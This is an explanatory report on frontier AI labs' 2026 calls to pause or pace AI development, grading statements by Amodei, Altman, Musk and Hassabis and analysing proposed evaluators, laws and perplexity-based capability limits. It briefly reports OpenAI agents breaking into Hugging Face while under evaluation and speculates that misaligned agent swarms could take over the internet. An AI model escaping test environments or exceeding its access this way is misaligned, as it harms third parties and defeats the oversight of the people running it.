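# When and why AI labs publicly endorse a pause

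## What counts as an AI lab endorsing a pause?

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2026 the leaders of several of them began to call for slower AI progress. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that labs must improve their models more slowly, and within nine hours leaders at three rival companies had backed him, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he was open to a global pause. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he said that the United States should pause only if China did too, and that the chances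 of that were "very low", "but we should try".

People use "pause" to mean at least four different things, and whether Amodei supports a pause depends on which one they mean.

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis was among those who backed Amodei in September. Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's CEO in August to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

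### Pause, pacing, conditional pause, option to pause

A *pause* is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The best-known call for one is an open letter against giant AI experiments, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. According to the institute's *Statement* (2026), Musk signed the letter, but nobody heeded it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for halting AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international deal. Work would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

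*Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (get them to behave as intended), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also says that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. For example, Anthropic announced around the start of December that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This lengthens one part of the development cycle while training continues.

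A *conditional pause* is a promise to stop if a stated condition holds. The condition may concern rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic raised the subject in June 2026, it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions". The condition may instead concern danger. Amodei wrote in a parenthesis in his November essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. The lab itself judges whether this second kind of condition holds, and it can also withdraw the promise. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, noted that Anthropic had already walked back a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

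An *option to pause* is weaker still. It means having the technical and legal means to slow or stop later, without deciding to do so now. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared the current situation to a car with a gas pedal but no brake. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build such tools.

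These distinctions resolve most of the apparent contradiction in Amodei's position. He wants pacing now, opposes a halt by the United States alone, and would like a pause that included China. One of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that reason loses its force if China also stops. But another was that AI brings great benefits, and a global pause would delay those too, so some of the contradiction remains.

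Press coverage often fails to distinguish between the four. Anthropic's June post asked for the option to slow down or temporarily pause, but Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described it as a call for the world's major labs to do so.

### A scale of endorsement

The labs' statements also differ in how much they commit the speaker to. Most fall into one of five levels, ordered roughly by how much each would require a lab to give up.

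1. Approving the idea in principle. Anthropic wrote in June that slowing the technology, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing", in a passage that the Internet Governance Project (2026), a critic of the company, quotes at length. A sentence like that binds nobody.
2. Asking for an option. The July letter belongs here.
3. Promising to stop if others do. Clear cases are scarce. Anthropic's June conditions come close, but describing what a workable pause would need is not the same as undertaking to join one.
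4. Backing binding law. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval, Amodei adds that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability.
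5. Stopping alone. After OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A level of endorsement has to be stated together with what is being endorsed. Amodei is at level four for pacing but no higher than level three for a pause, and a headline saying that he "backs a slowdown" obscures the difference. Delaying a release is also different from pausing training. When OpenAI held back its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards, it could still have been training the successor at full speed.

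The order is only approximate. A lab gives up less by supporting a bill it expects to die in committee than by privately halting for a few weeks. It may even give up less under a law that slows every competitor equally than by making a sincere promise.

### Who is speaking

Amodei wrote the September essay in a personal capacity, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). But he also writes in it that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", referring to placing embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access) inside the company. That sentence is a corporate commitment, while the arguments around it are a chief executive's views and should not be given the same weight. The June post, by contrast, came from the company itself.

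A chief executive's endorsement can be stronger or weaker than the company's. OpenAI's official response to the July letter was that "at some point in the future" progress might become so fast that the world would need to pace it. By September Altman was saying "we need to pace the frontier". The company's position may have changed in those six weeks, or Altman may have gone further than the company had, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which. Hassabis's endorsement is even harder to classify, because he was a chairman who had handed Gemini to someone else.

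Employees' signatures are a third kind of evidence. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the day the letter appeared, with 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Senior people were over-represented among the signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz lists only individuals from Google DeepMind and notes that Musk's company is absent.

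The letter's 1,224 signatures do not all count as endorsements of a pause. Mowshowitz credits the letter's success to its wording, which separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one and avoided the word "pause". One OpenAI signatory wrote that he did not favour stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent.

### Why a lab might want to slow down and keep going

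Much of the labs' case rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors with little human input. People used to do all the work of building a model, but they now hand much of it to existing models, which write code and run experiments. Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, put Claude's share of the company's newly merged code at more than 80%. Humans still decide which problems are worth pursuing. If models took over that part as well, each generation could build the next. If each were also better at the job than the last, the cycle would speed up, leaving less time to check each model. Anthropic said in June that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. Critics doubt that it is near, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

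A lab that believes all this could stop. The usual explanation for why it doesn't is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, suppose two labs can each slow down or race. If both slow down, both are safer and neither loses ground. But a lab that races can take the lead if the other slows down, and avoids falling behind if the other races. So both race, and both end up with the danger they wanted to avoid.

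An enforceable agreement would let labs stop racing one another, which is why so many of the statements ask for government involvement and verification. Verification is the hard part because, as Anthropic pointed out in June, labs can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and whoever carried on in secret "could inherit the lead".

The dilemma makes sincerity hard to observe. A lab that is truly frightened and a lab that is merely talking will both call for a collective slowdown and both keep training in the meantime. (It also assumes that racing really is the better choice for each lab taken singly. If racing carries a large enough risk of disaster for the racer, that can fail, and the formal models of when restraint pays turn on it.)

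### Four possible motives

If labs call for a slowdown because they are losing the race, we would expect the calls to come from labs that have fallen behind, soon after a rival's leap or a delay of their own, and to favour a halt or a cap that binds whoever is in front. We would also expect leading labs to keep quiet. But a leader might instead call for a slowdown to freeze the ranking while it is on top. Together, these two motives could explain a call from any lab, so the explanation is testable only if it is limited to labs that are behind.

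If labs endorse a pause because they fear recursive self-improvement, we should expect the endorsements to come from labs whose own models already do much of the research, and within those labs from the technical staff who see it happen. They would speak up when internal measurements show acceleration, regardless of the political calendar. They would ask for limits on the self-improvement process itself, such as how soon a new model may work on its successor, and would accept limits that hurt their own company. Anthropic's 14-day wait is this kind of limit, though two weeks is a small sacrifice.

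If labs endorse a pause because of backlash after an incident, we would expect the lab at fault to speak first, within days or weeks, and to ask for remedies that fit the failure, such as better containment or outside audits. We would also expect its interest to fade as the coverage does. But incidents also give labs new information about the risks. Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents in the break-in belonged to a competitor. He argued that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. This looks more like the incident changing his mind than damage control, although he conceded that Anthropic had had milder incidents too.

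In September, Berkowitz offered pressure from lawmakers as the explanation. The midterm elections were about seven weeks away, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If this explanation is right, we would expect labs to speak up as bills gain support and to ask for something milder than the bill under consideration, ideally with protection from state laws or lawsuits. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a blunter test. He said OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government, and that if they did not, he would conclude they were seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. The prisoner's dilemma weakens that test, because a lab that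 sincerely wants a pause might still not slow down if it expects its rivals to keep going.

These motives can act together. In 2026, Anthropic's post on self-improvement, the Hugging Face break-in and the pre-election alarm in Congress all fell between early June and mid-September, so timing is weak evidence for any one motive. The Fudan article also stresses that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier in the same week as its June post, which could explain the post without any of the four motives. The motives should be easier to tell apart by what a lab asks for, and what it gives up before anyone forces it to, than by when it speaks.

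A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. Whether AI is close to building its own successors depends on how the models perform, not on whether the company saying so has something to sell. Motive matters for other questions, such as whether a lab's proposed remedy benefits the lab, and whether the lab will still want that remedy once its market position changes.

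## What have the labs said about slowing down?

### Promises made before 2026

In 2018, when no lab was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise would typically take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

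This clause in OpenAI's charter fits the scale of endorsement badly. Honouring it would have required OpenAI to stop even if nobody else did, which is as much as a lab gives up at level five. But the rival would have carried on with OpenAI's help, so AI progress might not have slowed at all. OpenAI also kept a lot of discretion, because it would decide which rivals counted as safety-conscious and settle the details case by case. It wrote in the same charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence, which is a reason never to fall far enough behind for the clause to apply. OpenAI left the clause out of the new principles it issued in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

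Two OpenAI essays from 2023 discuss limiting the speed of AI development, as opposed to leaving the race. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February, Altman said that the charter clause and a cap on investors' returns kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. He wanted "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" to rise, and thought that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grew. In the second essay, published in May, Altman and fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading labs could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year, with the backing of an international body.

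OpenAI was describing pacing, though not by that name, more than three years before Amodei's essay. Both proposals belong at level one because OpenAI named no rate or date and did not commit to doing anything itself.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter between those two essays, in March 2023. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also quoted Altman's sentence about limiting the growth of computing power and said the time to do so had already come.

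Besides Musk, who had not yet announced his own lab, the signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind, according to The Decoder. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not.

Altman gave his reasons at an MIT event in April, saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to Gizmodo, he agreed that the safety bar had to rise as capabilities became more serious, but said the letter was not "the optimal way to address it". He also said that OpenAI was not training a new version of GPT-4 at the time.

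So a pause that spring might have interrupted little of OpenAI's work. It would still have weakened OpenAI's competitive position, because rivals could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 while OpenAI couldn't train anything more powerful. Altman didn't give this as a reason, and his complaint that the letter lacked detail was fair, since it contained no test for "more powerful than GPT-4". But any lab in OpenAI's position would have had a reason to dislike the proposal, whatever it thought of the risks.

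At the end of May, Altman did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, as did Hassabis and Amodei. They agreed in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that 22 words left little room for the nuance Altman had found lacking in the earlier letter. Although the three lab leaders were willing to say publicly that AI might kill everyone, the statement falls below level one because it doesn't call for a slowdown, and a person could sign it while opposing one.

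### Promises to stop if the danger grew

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it did not know how hard alignment would be and described what it would do in easier and harder cases. If alignment proved impossible in practice, Anthropic saw its job as collecting the evidence and sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from developing dangerous AI. This is level one, and it applies only in a case that might never arise.

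In September 2023 Anthropic published the first *safety framework*, a policy that ties safeguards, or a halt, to levels of model capability. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) summarises its central commitment as never training a system unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the highest risk tier, "critical", until it can build better controls.

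As written, these promises are stronger than almost anything the same companies said in 2026. A lab that kept one would reach level five because it would stop once its own tests showed too much danger, whatever its rivals did. The weakness is that the lab sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic dropped the central commitment from its policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued.

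Anthropic and OpenAI each withdrew a promise to step back alone within about three months of each other, in the same year that their leaders began asking everyone to slow down together. A charitable reading is that if stopping alone achieves nothing, it makes sense to push for an agreement instead. A less charitable one is that labs are much less likely to have to keep a promise that depends on every rival.

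### Davos and Anthropic's June post

Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Amodei shared a stage at Davos in January 2026, in a World Economic Forum session titled *The Day After AGI*. That week, Hassabis said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", so that society could get the transition right. Amodei replied, "I would prefer that", and added that the world would be better off. On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined in, and he replied, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported all three remarks.

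All of this is level one, including the last answer, in which Hassabis said what he would argue for but not what DeepMind would do. Both men added that they couldn't slow down alone, and Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with the other side. At the same meeting, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney described a rupture in the international order, which is why Transformer's Shakeel Hashim thought nobody was in a position to give the two executives the help they were calling for.

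Anthropic went further on 4 June, speaking as a company. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, which puts the statement at level two. They also wrote of Anthropic, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", if systems existed for checking that others had really slowed or stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

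This sentence commits Anthropic to more than the list of conditions that most of the press quoted, and no other lab has come as close to level three. It falls slightly short because the checking systems did not exist, although Anthropic undertook to do research towards them, and because "we expect that we would" is a forecast, while level three requires a promise. Favaro and Clark wrote that a single lab could stop immediately, but that doing so alone would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

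Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Hassabis had accepted the idea of a universal pause five months earlier while answering a question on a panel, but Anthropic put the idea in writing and offered to work on it.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask only for the US government to back international work on tools that could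 "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

The request is for tools, and the government could grant it without any lab slowing down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but did want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was made on the day of publication and contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic staff account for 47% of all signatures. Another 62 came from Meta staff, and 18 came from smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

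The senior signatories included:

- at Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders Kaplan, Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- at OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen
- at Google DeepMind, the chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and the head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan
- at Meta, the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao
- at Thinking Machines, the chief scientist, John Schulman.

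Of the four men who would speak up on 12 September, only Amodei is among the prominent signatories whom Mowshowitz names.

The signers had different reasons for signing. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Schulman hoped the labs would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao at OpenAI thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder.

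The letter's wording is broad enough for all of them, and some critics thought it was too broad. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants the race to superintelligence to stop, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but "softpedaling". He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, while many signatories would privately mean machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was right, since a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatories. As a result, readers can learn little from a signature about how worried the signatory is.

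Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition" and cited its June research. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Altman had also used the phrase "at some point" in February 2023, so OpenAI's stated timing had hardly changed in three and a half years.

The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. The only level-five action by any of these labs is OpenAI's halt in training after the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz, based on a podcast interview with Altman, described the halt as at least partial. It was a response to a specific failure inside the company, and Altman did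 not present it as a step towards a wider slowdown.

### 12 September 2026

The best-known statements came within nine hours on a single Saturday, according to the times Berkowitz gives. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay. His central claim was that "we must slow the pace" at which labs improve their models' capabilities, and he added that progress would still seem fast. At about 11 a.m., Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through, "but the direction is correct".

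Berkowitz concluded that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. The four men who spoke for the labs had all endorsed one, but they differed widely in how much they committed to.

Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, called on governments to require the same of other frontier labs, and asked for government support for limits on the rate of progress. This was an outline of level four, and he added the legislative details in November. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces Altman's post in full. The post makes one commitment, which concerns outside scrutiny. Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". He also agreed with Amodei about speed and said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, but OpenAI could have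 kept its commitment without training anything more slowly.

Musk's three words didn't commit him to anything, but they were news because, as Berkowitz noted, he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. He had signed the 2023 letter, but that came from a non-profit outside the industry. Hassabis approved of the direction, with a reservation about details. A month earlier, he had given up the job in which he could have slowed Gemini down himself. On speed, Altman, Musk and Hassabis were therefore all at level one, where Hassabis had been since January.

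The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) was more cautious than Berkowitz and called it unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits or safety checks. Still, lab leaders went further that day than they had in January, when two said that a slower pace would be nice if it were possible. By the evening of 12 September, four had said in writing that it was the right course, knowing that their rivals could quote them.

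### What changed Amodei's mind

Of the four, only Amodei has explained at length why he favours slowing down now but did not in 2023. He writes that the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out serious deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave labs even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and the labs spent that time on alignment.

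The argument for pausing later rather than now has merit, and it does not depend on any lab's market position. The value of a pause depends on what people can learn during it, and they can learn more about misbehaving agents once such agents exist. The argument also fits the plan Anthropic described in 2023 to collect evidence first and sound the alarm if the evidence was worrying.

But it doesn't cover everything Amodei now says in favour of slowing down. He also argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", which was just as true in 2023. The signatories of the 2023 letter also had an answer to his question. They wanted the labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and lawmakers to build up regulation. Both jobs could start before models were able to hack.

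If, as Amodei argues, a slowdown is pointless until models are capable enough to be worth studying, it has to happen after they reach that point but before they become dangerous. His own estimates suggest that labs may not have long to study them. He dates the sharp acceleration in AI progress to roughly the summer of 2026, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

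Altman has given no comparable account. He objected in 2023 that the letter did not specify where to pause, and he did not specify this in his September post either.

The table places the main statements on the scale of endorsement. "None" means that the speaker did not endorse slowing down at all.

| Lab and speaker | Date | Wording | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | 2018 | "stop competing with and start assisting" a safer project near AGI | 5 if triggered, though AI overall might not slow |
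| OpenAI, Altman | February 2023 | Labs may at some point need to limit growth in computing power | 1 |
| Anthropic, *Core Views* | March 2023 | Would sound the alarm if alignment proved impossible | 1 |
| OpenAI, Altman on the six-month letter | April 2023 | Not "the optimal way to address it" | None |
| OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | May 2023 | Labs could agree on a yearly limit to capability growth | 1 |
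| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, their chief executives | May 2023 | Extinction risk "should be a global priority" | None |
| Anthropic, safety framework | September 2023 | No training without adequate safety measures | 5 if triggered; dropped February 2026 |
| OpenAI, safety framework | December 2023 | Pause development at "critical" risk | 5 if triggered |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | January 2026 | "a slightly slower pace"; "I think so" to a universal pause | 1 |
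| Anthropic, Amodei | January 2026 | "I would prefer that" | 1 |
| Anthropic, June post | 4 June 2026 | "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | 2, close to 3 |
| OpenAI, Altman | July 2026 | The break-in forced a pause in its own training | 5, at least in part |
| Anthropic, on the July letter | July 2026 | "We support this petition" | 2 |
| OpenAI, on the July letter | July 2026 | Pacing needed "at some point in the future" | 2 |
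| Anthropic, Amodei | 12 September 2026 | "We must slow the pace" | 4 in outline |
| SpaceXAI, Musk | 12 September 2026 | "Dario is right" | 1 |
| OpenAI, Altman | 12 September 2026 | "we need to pace the frontier" | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | 12 September 2026 | "the direction is correct" | 1 |
| Anthropic, Amodei | November 2026 | Proposes a law on pacing; a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" | 4 for pacing, none for a pause |

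## What terms do the labs attach to slowing down?

### Amodei's three steps

The other lab leaders endorsed a slower pace in September but left most of the details to Amodei. He proposed three steps, which labs and governments would not have to take strictly in order.

Amodei began with embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab would give continuing access to a team from an organisation such as METR, which independently tests AI models. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

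A lab could admit evaluators and still train at full speed. But admitting them doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, so Anthropic could commit to it immediately. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called Anthropic's unilateral measures modest.

Labs in democratic countries would first agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

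Global coordination would involve authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought the most feasible agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be harder still. He argued that a country could go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" with little loss of strategic advantage, and that this could make AI much safer.

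Amodei summed up this step in November by saying that the United States would keep its export controls in place while it talked to China. He also praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, but it wouldn't restrict what either country builds, so it would be a smaller commitment than any of the agreements on his list.

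### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Three of them (risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators) would mostly give outsiders information about what the labs are doing. The other two, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a requirement to pace the frontier, would restrain the labs directly.

The most concrete term is a speed limit, under which a lab that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would give people time to examine the model before it influenced its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has for now adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

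Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading the new essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

A lab can keep working with its old model while it waits to use a new one, so the delay to its research depends on how much the new model would have helped. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a lab that waits 14 days still does work that would take seven days with the new model, so it loses only seven days. Häggström's illustration includes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over those six generations, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay research by about six weeks in total, while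 a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months.

If each model sped up research by only a fifth, the same waits would delay a lab by a third as much. So the rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and more effect as self-improvement gets faster, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down. But the rule limits only when a lab can use a model to build the next one, so a lab could obey it and still make each model far more capable than the last.

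### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (quoted in Downes, 2026). There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people themselves became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They added that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make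 the same commitment.

To measure capability they pointed to *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen in training. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on:

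perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had narrowed every choice to four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

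Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or *pretraining loss*. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. *Reinforcement learning* then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that the other techniques mainly harness it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.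 This is a conditional pause in this report's terms, because a lab that reached the limit before the milestone would have to stop.

Pachocki left the first limit to a future industry standard, but he said he expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for a test set drawn from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to get through Pachocki's range at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. Limits spaced 0.02 apart would therefore require a new safety milestone every couple of months.

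Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the two principles, because a limit that loosens as confidence grows will bind a lab only if someone else judges that confidence. Pachocki's version requires more, but it still needs a number and a definition of the milestone.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets out.

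A limit on pretraining loss would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own perplexity figures support this objection. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining, so a perplexity limit would have done little to slow it.

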